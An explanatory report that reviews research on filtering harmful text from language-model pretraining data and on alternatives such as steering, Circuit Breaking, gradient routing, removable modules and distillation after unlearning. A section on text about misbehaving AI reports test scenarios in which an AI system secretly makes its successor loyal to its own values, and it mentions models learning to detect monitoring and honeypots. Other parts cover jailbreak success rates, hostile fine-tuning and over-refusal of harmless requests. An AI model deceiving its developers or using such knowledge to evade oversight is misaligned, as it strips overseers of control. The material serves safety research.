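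They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was an instruction in the prompt to be respectful. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained them to prefer the better of two answers. They also tried steering, which doesn't change the parameters. They found the direction in a model's internal activations that best separated toxic from harmless text, then pushed the activations away from the toxic side while the model was writing.

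The table compares models trained on no 4chan text with models whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Toxicity, scored from 0 to 100, measures how toxic the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts were, many of them about minorities. Loss measures how badly the models predicted ordinary web text, so a rise means the correction damaged the model.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean text | Loss, 10% 4chan |
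|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic. With any of the corrections, it became less toxic than the clean model, although the difference was small for supervised fine-tuning and the instruction. Steering gave the clearest result. Weak steering made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, and it harmed ordinary prediction much less.

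Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model represents many more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. The researchers measure the entanglement of concept *i* as

*E*ᵢ = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|,

where each *v* is a direction of length one. Entanglement is 0 if a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it coincides with another one. Suppose that the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.9 with the direction for human anatomy. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also shifts them 9 units along anatomy, which would spoil the model's writing about medicine. With an overlap of 0.3, the same push shifts them only 3 units.

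In a tiny artificial model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data had a more entangled direction than the others. With more examples, its entanglement fell towards the average. The evidence from the OLMo models is indirect. Simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activations of a model trained with 25% 4chan text than from those of a model trained without it. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but a few parts of the model gained much more, and steering acts only on the 30 parts where detection works best.

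The result is a good reason not to assume that cleaner text always makes a better-behaved model, but a weaker reason to add abuse to training data. Steering helped most with about 10% 4chan text, and the best amount for a larger model could be very different. The researchers also added posts from a single extreme forum to an already filtered collection, so they didn't compare ordinary web text with and without a filter.

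For an open-weight model, the uncorrected scores matter too, because anyone who runs the model can leave out the steering or the instruction. The model would then be more toxic than one trained on clean text. Li and colleagues found that, with strong steering, automated jailbreaks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean model. However, they used only 200 prompts, so the difference could be due to chance. Without steering, the attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models.

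### Teaching a model about harmful text

A developer can keep information about harmful behaviour in the training data without keeping the original text. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages as explanations of why their content was harmful. They also turned the worst pages into conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses, then rewrote these conversations as articles with a moral lesson. They wanted the model to learn to refuse during pretraining rather than only afterwards.

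The researchers also inserted a marker into harmful passages, so that the model would learn to predict the marker when a text was turning harmful. When the model writes, a program called SafeBeam tracks several possible continuations and drops those where the marker is likely to come next.

Together, these measures cut the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%. The model did no worse on standard tests of ability, but it refused somewhat more harmless requests. Because this result is for all the measures combined, it is little evidence of what filtering does alone. When O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on its own, it gave hardly any protection against harmful fine-tuning.

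Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, came closer to separating the effects of filtering from those of teaching. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and varied when the rewritten pages and refusals first appeared. One model had them from the start. Two others trained only on text rated safe for the first 20% or 60% of training and had the rewritten material after that. The last trained only on text rated safe, as a model would if its developer relied entirely on filtering.

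Before any post-training, the researchers gave each model the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. With ordinary methods of generating text, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. The two that began with safe text and switched after 20% or 60% were the safest, and they also resisted optimised jailbreaks better than the others. After harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, switching early (at 0% or 20%) worked best. With SafeBeam, switching at 0% worked best, probably because it gave the model the most practice at predicting the marker.

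Teaching models about harm did not obviously make them less useful. Average scores on seven tests of ability ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model trained on the rewritten material from the start scored highest. Models that were given this material earlier also refused fewer harmless requests, even though their training data contained more refusals.

None of the four models Sam and colleagues compared was trained on ordinary unfiltered text, so the comparison can't show that filtering makes a model less safe than not filtering. The model trained only on safe text was also trained without the examples of refusals, which may explain its poor result better than the absence of harmful text does. Sam and colleagues describe this model's training as equivalent to the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, but their filter removed text that a classifier had rated harmful for any reason. O'Brien and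 colleagues removed documents about biological threats, which can leave plenty of abusive text in the training data.

### Why behaviour is harder to filter out

An invented example illustrates O'Brien and colleagues' explanation that precise facts appear in few documents. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the documents it should, and its mistakes are independent. If a laboratory detail appears in three documents, the filter removes all three about 86% of the time. If a million documents contain insults, the filter leaves about 50,000, which is more than enough for a model to learn from.

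The toxicity experiments also suggest that filtering can make bad behaviour harder for a model to recognise. To avoid such behaviour, a model has to distinguish it from acceptable behaviour, and it seems to learn this partly from seeing both. A model trained on very little hateful text may have trouble telling a hateful remark from a blunt one. This problem doesn't arise with dangerous knowledge, such as how to enhance a virus, because the aim is only that the model can't explain it.

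A developer who filters out a subject may also want the model to refuse questions about it. If models need examples of a subject to recognise it, filtering might make those refusals harder to teach.

Rathi and Radford tested this with their 1.8-billion-parameter models, whose training data they had filtered to remove medicine. They trained chat versions of the models to refuse health questions and answer everyday requests as usual, then tried them on new examples of both. They repeated the training three times with different random starting points.

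The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, but it didn't refuse everyday requests noticeably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the baseline and answered everyday requests normally. The document-filtered model refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model can easily recognise a subject that was filtered out of its training data, because the words are unfamiliar. The model trained with token removal had not seen the flagged medical words during pretraining, so they would have stood out in a question. Toxic text doesn't stand out in this way, because it consists mostly of words the model has seen many times in other contexts.

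The poor result for document filtering also fits this explanation. The filter left scattered medical passages in the documents it kept, so medical terms were not entirely new to the model, but the model had not been trained on enough medical text to recognise the subject as well as the baseline could. Rathi and Radford did not test this directly. The poor result is awkward for developers because the large public experiments on dangerous knowledge all used document filtering.

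Another test supports the idea that models recognise unfamiliar words rather than the subject itself. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to separate medical from non-medical words. The classifiers worked almost as well on filtered models as on the baseline, and the difference shrank as the models grew. But they did much worse on filtered models at separating words about neurology from words about infectious disease, because both subjects were missing from those models' training.

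A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse a whole missing subject, but would struggle to teach it to refuse only some questions within that subject. A model filtered for virology might refuse questions about vaccines as readily as questions about enhancing a virus. It might also refuse harmless questions about other subjects that were rare in its training data, such as a minor language or an obscure craft. The everyday requests in this experiment would probably not have revealed that problem.

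### Text about misbehaving AI

Models may also learn how to behave from what people write about AI. The web contains many stories about machines that turn on their makers, and research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. A model asked to act as an AI assistant could imitate the AI in these texts. Researchers call a model "misaligned" if it acts against its developers' intentions, and they call this effect self-fulfilling misalignment.

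*Alignment Pretraining* tests the idea with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on unfiltered text plus about 1% of artificial documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in difficult situations.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' instructions or make it secretly loyal to the system's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training. The artificial documents described situations like those in the questions based on articles, but none described the situations in the textbook questions, so the textbook questions tested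 whether the effect carried over to new cases.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly helped, and this result is the best evidence that removing text can improve behaviour. But adding examples of good behaviour helped about twice as much, and doing both worked no better than adding the examples alone. Many of the added documents described an AI system that considered a misaligned action and decided against it, so the model learned about both the misaligned option and the better one, whereas the filtered model was trained on almost no text about either.

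However, a model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. So would one that always chose the first answer, because the researchers presented each pair in both orders. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to that level, which suggests only a weak preference rather than a consistent tendency to deceive its developers. The 51% for the model trained on bad examples is even closer to what guessing would produce.

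All four models then went through the same post-training, and the researchers tested them again with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra examples of AI behaving badly was less misaligned than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that the bad examples may have made misaligned behaviour easier to correct, as training on 4chan posts did for toxicity.

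The timing of good examples mattered much less than timing does for knowledge. When the researchers added them only during the last 1% of training, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout training. A developer can therefore add good examples near the end of training without repeating an expensive run.

Answers to short two-choice questions are weak evidence of how a capable agent would act over days of work, and these models were too small to be tested on work that long. The researchers trained each model only once. They also found that good examples did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

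Filtering text about AI could still be useful for removing knowledge. A model might learn to work out when someone is watching it from descriptions of how developers monitor its written reasoning, or of honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that developers set up as tests. Both *Alignment Pretraining* and Rathi and Radford suggest filtering such text. These specific facts should be easier to remove than a general tendency to deceive, but neither team tested whether removing them works.

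### Traits that pass through harmless-looking text

A filter can only remove text that it can recognise as harmful. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can pick up a trait from text in which nobody would see it, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a later paper on the effect, gives the example of a "teacher" model that is told to be obsessed with cats and then writes something unrelated, such as continuations of lists of numbers. The researchers then fine-tune a "student" model on these lists.

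The student sometimes shows a preference for cats, and not only when asked about its favourite animal, even though the lists never mention them. A filter that searched the lists for references to cats would find nothing to remove. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models from OpenAI, and also in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open-weight model. Another team found it in Gemma 3 4B.

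The effect seems to occur only when the two models are closely related. Cloud and colleagues did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the trait passes through quirks the two models share rather than through a hidden message that any model could learn. The later paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is right, pretraining may be much less susceptible, because it adjusts all the parameters.

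Ordinary web text should carry little risk of this kind, because people wrote most of it and the rest comes from many different models. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another model with the same base. For example, a developer might train a restricted copy of a filtered model on the removed documents, then use that copy to write training examples for the public version. A filter that checked the examples for dangerous content might miss a trait that the copy had acquired. But the experiments with number lists concern preferences and other traits, and a fondness for cats is much simpler than a laboratory method. They give no reason to think that a model could learn detailed technical knowledge this way.

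## What can be combined with filtering or replace it?

Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model protects it better against some prompts but helps little once an attacker can train the model. With the main alternatives to filtering, a model learns the dangerous material and the developer removes it later. One alternative confines the knowledge to parameters that the developer can delete. Another applies unlearning to a model, then trains a new model on its outputs. Both have come close to matching filtering in small experiments. None of the models had more than 6.9 billion parameters, and most tests of the alternatives measured how well models predict text rather than how well they answer questions.

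### Adding Circuit Breaking

As a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Circuit Breaking adds a small set of parameters, called LoRA adapters, to several layers of a finished model and trains them. The training aims to keep the activations for harmless examples the same and to turn those for harmful examples at right angles to the original ones. The later layers learned to use activations that point in the original direction, so they get little usable information from the new ones.

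O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version with latent adversarial training, which repeatedly alters the model's activations to bring out harmful answers while training the model not to give them. The two versions performed about equally well overall.

In 6.9-billion-parameter models, Circuit Breaking lowered multiple-choice scores on the target domain more than filtering did, and it held up better when the prompt contained 16 solved questions. Filtering lowered cloze scores more and held up better against an optimised prefix.

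With both filtering and Circuit Breaking, the solved questions no longer helped the model, and its other scores were about the same. The combination also resisted direct manipulation of the activations better than filtering alone, which had been weak against this attack on multiple-choice questions. The two defences complement each other because filtering limits what the model knows, while Circuit Breaking disrupts how it processes any text on the subject, including the solved questions and, in the open-book test, a supplied abstract.

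The better resistance to manipulated activations may matter less than it seems, because anyone who can alter a model's activations directly has its parameters and can usually fine-tune it as well. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to undo Circuit Breaking. O'Brien and colleagues say only that the combination "might offer slight improvements" in tamper resistance, so nearly all the lasting protection in an open-weight model comes from the filter. Circuit Breaking is more useful in a closed model, whose users can write prompts but can't retrain it, although the developer can also screen requests with classifiers.

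Circuit Breaking has a drawback that tests of general ability don't measure. If a vaccine researcher gives the model a virology paper, Circuit Breaking hinders the model from using it as much as it would for an attacker. A developer who kept dual-use papers in a database for trusted users would need to give those users a version of the model without Circuit Breaking.

Circuit Breaking may also help with harmful behaviour, where filtering is weak. O'Brien and colleagues tested Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models using prompts that contained examples of harmful requests and answers. The model trained on text filtered for toxicity was substantially more vulnerable to these prompts than the one trained on unfiltered text, but Circuit Breaking was effective on these models.

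### Training on false biology

A more ambitious addition to filtering is to teach the model falsehoods about the subject, so that an attacker has to correct its beliefs as well as supply the missing knowledge. Researchers at Anthropic had already changed a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried this at a larger scale by mixing two false versions of their target papers into the midtraining data of filtered models. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice. The other changed the text radically and constantly referred to school-level cell biology.

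Models trained on the false papers seemed slightly slower to regain the target knowledge during hostile fine-tuning, but only on multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, training on the papers gave no added protection and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models had become better at using clues in the questions.

They also blame the way they produced the papers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote each one separately, so the errors in different papers were unrelated. If one paper says that a protein opens a cell's membrane and another says that it repairs DNA, a model has no consistent falsehood to learn. Documents that all repeated the same false account might work better, but the developer would have to plan a false version of a whole field, and the model would give confident wrong answers to legitimate users.

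### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Gradient routing lets a model train on a target domain, such as virology, but controls which part of the network stores the knowledge. Ordinary training calculates a gradient for every parameter, which shows how to change that parameter to reduce the prediction error. All the parameters change, so knowledge of virology spreads through the network. With gradient routing, text about virology changes only a marked part of the network, which the developer can later delete.

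*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the technique, which can confine learning to parts of a model as small as single neurons or as large as whole modules. It affects only training, so the finished model doesn't need a mechanism to direct each text to the right part.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. They marked a small part of each layer for the target domain, such as one of 32 attention heads (which combine information from different words) and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each word separately. They then sorted the training text into the three groups shown in the table.

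| Text | Parameters used for the prediction | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | All | Marked only |
| Labelled as harmless | Unmarked only | Unmarked only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

For target text, the software calculates every gradient as usual, then sets those of the unmarked parameters to zero. For harmless text, it switches off the marked parameters, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Only some of the harmless text needs this treatment. In an experiment with Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues labelled a tenth of the non-biology text as harmless and left the rest unlabelled. At the end of training, they set the marked parameters to zero.

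### When the labels are wrong

If a filter misses a document, the whole model can learn from it. Gradient routing can still limit the damage from a missed document, because the part of the model marked for deletion has already begun to specialise. If that part holds most of the model's Spanish, for example, training on an unlabelled Spanish story mostly changes that part, so deleting the part also removes most of what the model learned from the story. Researchers call this effect absorption.

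Shilov and colleagues tested absorption with their English and Spanish children's stories by leaving some of the Spanish unlabelled. They measured leakage, the share of the unlabelled Spanish that the model in effect still learned from after the deletion. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. The final model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. A filter would have had to catch nearly 99.9% of the Spanish to do as well.

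Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, the measurements may understate leakage, because deleting part of a model can make it give Spanish words extremely low probabilities even if it still knows some Spanish. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main comparisons but not in their leakage figures. The method also slowed the model's learning of English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model ended up about as good at English as a filtered model was four-fifths of the way through training.

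The Wikipedia experiment used Wikipedia's own automatic topic labels, which contain real errors. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

The model trained with gradient masking predicted biology text worse than either filtered model. On the adjacent subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. So it seems to have learned chemistry and medicine from articles that the strict filter discarded, while learning less of the biology in them than the weakly filtered model did. On general subjects, it performed as if 5% or 6% of its training compute had been wasted (the paper gives both figures).

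Retraining the model on biology until it matched an unfiltered one took 92 million tokens, the same as for the strictly filtered model and slightly more than the 85 million for the weakly filtered one. A model treated with unlearning needed 13 million. The small difference between the first model and the weakly filtered one may come from the first model's slightly poorer general training. When the researchers compared versions of these two models with equal general ability, they recovered at the same rate in the later stages.

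### One model with 16 settings

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to several domains at once. Most of them work at the company AE Studio, which collaborated with Anthropic on the research. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module to every layer for each target domain. The output of a layer is

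*h*ₒᵤₜ = *E*₁(*h*ᵢₙ) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*ᵢₙ) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*ᵢₙ),

where *h*ᵢₙ is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the general-purpose part, and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if the developer switches that module on and 0 if it is off. With four modules there are 2⁴ = 16 possible settings, all from one training run.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes freezing the general-purpose parameters whenever the model trains on target text, but in the main experiment these parameters also learned from target text about half the time, chosen at random. Letting them do so more often makes the complete model better at the domain but leaves more knowledge behind when the developer removes the module. During training on general text, the researchers sometimes switched on a random module so that the general-purpose parameters would work with or without it.

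The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The general text included scientific papers on other subjects, in the same format as those in the target domains. Without these, a model might predict virology papers badly only because it had never seen a scientific paper.

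Roland and colleagues measured knowledge as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means a model predicts virology text as well as the unfiltered baseline did after 60% of its training. An ideal public model would score 1 on general text and 0 on the target domain. GRAM came close to filtering on general text and on domains whose modules were on or off.

The researchers give more detailed figures for a small experiment in which they trained models with 26 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove knowledge of chosen topics. In the table, "copies" are versions of one model, each trained further on a different topic, and "adapters" are small sets of parameters, each trained on a different topic in place of a full copy. The unlearning method trained the finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the removed topics.

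| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Filtering did no better than a ratio of 0.77 on removed topics, even though that ratio looks like poor removal. Children's stories about aliens use much the same language as other children's stories, so a model can predict them fairly well without having seen any. The copies and adapters scored lower on removed topics partly because they were weaker at stories in general.

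GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering came when the researchers labelled only half of the training data for the 800-million-parameter models. Filtered models then had a ratio of 0.85 on the domains they were meant to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. But a filter that misses half of its target text is much worse than the word list in *Deep Ignorance*, which caught 98% of its target text in tests. The missing labels were also random, and a module might absorb much less if a classifier missed every paper in one language.

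False alarms remain a problem too. If a classifier labels ordinary immunology as virology, removing the module will also remove much of what the model learned from that material. Unlike with filtering, users who have the module switched on still have access to that knowledge.

Adapters matched GRAM in most of the 800-million-parameter tests and are simpler to add. They did worse when the researchers switched on several at once, while GRAM's modules worked together even though the model had never trained with all of them on. In the stories experiment, GRAM also handled 20 removable topics, although it removed each somewhat less completely.

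### Does the method hold up in larger models?

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. With both methods, the gap between the removed domains and the baseline grew with size. Rathi and Radford had found the same trend for filtering in smaller models. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because the researchers trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. They also tested only the setting with virology on and the other domains off. GRAM's result on virology at 5 billion parameters was oddly high, which they attribute to their training settings.

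The removed domains also became harder to restore as the models grew, partly because of how the test was designed. The researchers retrained models of every size on about half a million tokens from each removed domain, but the larger models had more pretraining text, so this attack supplied a smaller share of what the baseline had learned. The attack was also about 600 times smaller than O'Brien and colleagues' attack, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger one to recover some of the knowledge.

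All these results come from text prediction, so they don't show whether a GRAM model with its virology module off would fail to answer questions or carry out practical tasks, or whether post-training would weaken the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is unsure whether it ever will. Roland and colleagues concede that building it into a production system would take significant effort, and that some dual-use abilities may overlap too much with useful ones for any method to separate them.

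### Distilling a model that has been made to forget

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to copy the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. At each position in the text, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. Developers often do this to make a smaller, cheaper version of a model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that distillation can also make unlearning last.

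The researchers first asked why unlearning is so easy to undo. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. They also trained a randomly initialized model to copy the same outputs. When they retrained both copies on Korean, the originally bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the randomly initialized one learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. Two models can therefore behave alike even though only one retains the knowledge.

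Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher, because a developer who wants to remove knowledge doesn't have a perfectly filtered model to copy. Unlearning had made the teacher useless at Korean without fully removing the language from its parameters. The student started with random parameters and learned only from the teacher's outputs, so it copied the good English and useless Korean but not the knowledge of Korean that remained in the teacher's parameters. In some cases the students were almost as hard to retrain as models trained on filtered data. Students did worse when unlearning had damaged the teacher's useful abilities or left too much of the target knowledge behind.

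Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They set the student's starting parameters to

(1 − α) × (unlearned parameters) + αβ × (random noise).

Here α controls how much of the old model is removed, and β controls the strength of the noise. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with both at 1 the student starts from scratch. More damage made the knowledge harder to recover but took more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as perfect filtering and used 60% to 80% of the computing needed to retrain with filtered data.

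That saving applies to a developer who already has an unfiltered model. For a new model, distillation requires compute on top of ordinary pretraining, whereas filtering adds less than 1%. But with distillation after unlearning, the developer can decide after pretraining what to remove and doesn't have to classify the whole corpus. Unlearning needed labels for only about 0.01% of the training data in these experiments. A company that already plans to distil a model could add unlearning first with little extra compute.

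The method worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It made the biology and hacking knowledge tested by the WMDP benchmark harder to restore, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used for pretraining. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much repair a model of that size would need.

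### Separate models for vetted users

A developer can also train the public model on filtered data and give vetted users a copy trained further on the removed text. The developer would normally mix some general text into the further training so that the copy keeps its other abilities, and would then post-train both models.

If pretraining costs $100 million and the filter removes 0.1% of the text, training a copy on that text and twice as much general text would cost about $300,000, while a second full run would cost another $100 million. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge added after pretraining may be less effective than knowledge learned during it. But in Roland and colleagues' stories experiment, the copies did better than any other method on the topics they kept. They did worse on other stories, probably because the researchers held the total training budget fixed, which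 left less computing for the model the copies shared.

With one target domain and two groups of users, a removable module would therefore save little in training. It would save more in running the model, because a second large model needs its own chips even if only a few hundred biologists use it, while a module adds little work to a model that is already running. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, each module had 49 million parameters, so the four together made the model about a quarter larger.

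The advantage of modules over separate models grows with the number of domains. A virologist may need knowledge of virology but not hacking, while a security researcher may need the reverse. Offering every combination of four domains would take 16 separate models, or one model with four modules. Modules therefore make it practical to give each user only the knowledge their work requires.

Separate models are simpler to secure, because the public one never contains the restricted knowledge. With modules, a mistake in the switching software could give the wrong user access to that knowledge, and a thief who copied the complete model would get everything. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping the modules off the machines that serve the public, though that would give up some of the saving. Both approaches depend on vetting people correctly and keeping their accounts secure. For an open-weight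 release, the developer would have to delete the modules or publish only the filtered model.

A developer could also combine these methods, for example by filtering out material that no user should have and confining dual-use material to modules. The table compares the options, although the teams used different models, domains and tests.

| Option | Removal | Side effects | Tamper resistance | Cost | Largest model tested |
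|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Near chance on the cloze test | MMLU 0.1 to 1.7 points lower | Recovery still incomplete after 10,000 steps | Under 1% extra computing | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Filtering with Circuit Breaking | Similar, with better resistance to prompts | Blocks legitimate use of supplied papers | Little better than filtering alone | Filtering plus brief post-training | 6.9 billion |
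| Selective gradient masking | Better than filtering when labels are missing | Slightly worse on general text | Similar to filtering | Equivalent to 5–6% of training compute | 254 million |
| GRAM | Close to filtering, and better with half the labels missing | Small loss on general text | Close to filtering against a small attack | One training run and a somewhat larger model | 5 billion |
| Distillation after unlearning | Depends on the unlearned teacher | MMLU 4.88% lower in the largest test | Close to filtering in small models, less clear in larger ones | 60–80% of retraining, on top of the original run | About 2 billion |
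| Filtered model and a copy for vetted users | Same as filtering for the public | Copies can be weaker on general text | Same as filtering for the public model | Brief extra training and a second model to run | 800 million |

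## Which developers filter, and what have they reported?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have all reported removing text about weapons or hacking from training data. Moonshot seems to be the only one to have published scores for a released model with and without its filter, and those scores come from its own private test. Google has described its safety filtering only in general terms. The models in this section are mostly much larger than those in the public experiments, but nearly everything known about their filters comes from the companies, and outsiders can check very little of it.

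### What technical reports disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to find out how developers removed harmful text from pretraining data. They focused mainly on text that harms groups vulnerable to discrimination, so the survey is better evidence of how open developers are than of what they do about weapons. They found eight approaches. Some developers used only sources they trusted, such as Wikipedia and books, while others blocked listed websites, searched for listed words or ran a toxicity classifier. One of the eight, "safety policy", covers developers who relied on their own internal judgement.

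The developers of early models such as Google's BERT did not filter for harm. Some later developers published their filters and their data. C4, for example, exists in filtered and unfiltered versions, so anyone can see what its word list removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers of newer models usually withhold their filtering scripts and results, and that their reports describe the filtering only vaguely.

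Google's descriptions are typical. The Gemini team wrote that they "perform safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies", and the Gemma team mentioned rules and classifiers for removing "harmful or low-quality content". Neither description includes what counted as harmful or how much text Google removed. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Meta detected toxic text for Llama 3 but didn't remove it, and used that information at a later stage. They found no filtering strategy in the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 or Mistral's Mixtral.

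The survey covers models released up to 2024, and later reports may contain more about filtering. A developer may also have filtered its data without mentioning it. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 is among those that don't describe a filtering strategy, but the company later disclosed that it had built a weapons filter for GPT-4o, a successor.

Other developers mention filtering as a safety measure but use it on different material. Reflection, for example, removed personal data and sexual content for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection also tested Beam on 107 questions about practical virology, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model scored 52%, compared with 21.1% for human experts, and tied for third among 13 open models.

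Reflection still rates Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. By that standard, a developer has little reason to filter out virology as long as other open models contain as much knowledge of it.

### OpenAI's reused filter

OpenAI's main public statement on filtering concerns gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. In the model card, which describes the models' training and tests, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*). It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o.

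Reusing a filter saves work, but a filter good enough for a closed model may not be good enough for an open one, where no monitoring backs up the filter. OpenAI doesn't say in the quoted sentence whether it made the filter stricter for gpt-oss, what share of documents the filter removed, or how an unfiltered version of the model would have scored.

Wallace and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested what a hostile user might achieve by training gpt-oss further. They fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible at hacking contests and at biological tasks related to creating threats, letting it browse the web during training for the biological tasks. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas.

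This is a more demanding test than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions, and few developers have published anything like it. But o3 differs from gpt-oss in many ways besides filtering, so the comparison can't show how much the filter contributed. Web access also makes the filter's effect harder to see, because the model can look up some of what the filter removed.

Kyle O'Brien wrote in 2025 that his team's results and Anthropic's were hard to reconcile with what he called OpenAI's negative results on filtering. Casper and colleagues also treat Wallace and colleagues' work as an exception to the encouraging evidence. They conclude that filtering can prevent a model from gaining technical abilities, but that its effectiveness may depend on how a developer implements it.

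Several differences could explain the conflict. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so it may have learned more from whatever the filter missed. OpenAI's filter may also have removed a smaller part of the subject, or the tests may have depended more on reasoning and searching than on recall. Outsiders can't choose between these explanations without knowing how much text the filter removed and how a matching unfiltered model performed.

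### Why Anthropic relied on classifiers instead

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that filtering had removed a third of an Anthropic model's measured weapons knowledge. In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on social media why the company had decided that filtering was not the right defence against chemical and biological weapons.

Wei accepted that a model without this knowledge would be safer if it were jailbroken or stolen, but wrote that removing only text directly about these weapons had a relatively small effect on what Anthropic's models could do. Removing more of the surrounding science had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but that success would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. He was not sure the reduction in risk would be worth the loss to medicine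 and other life sciences.

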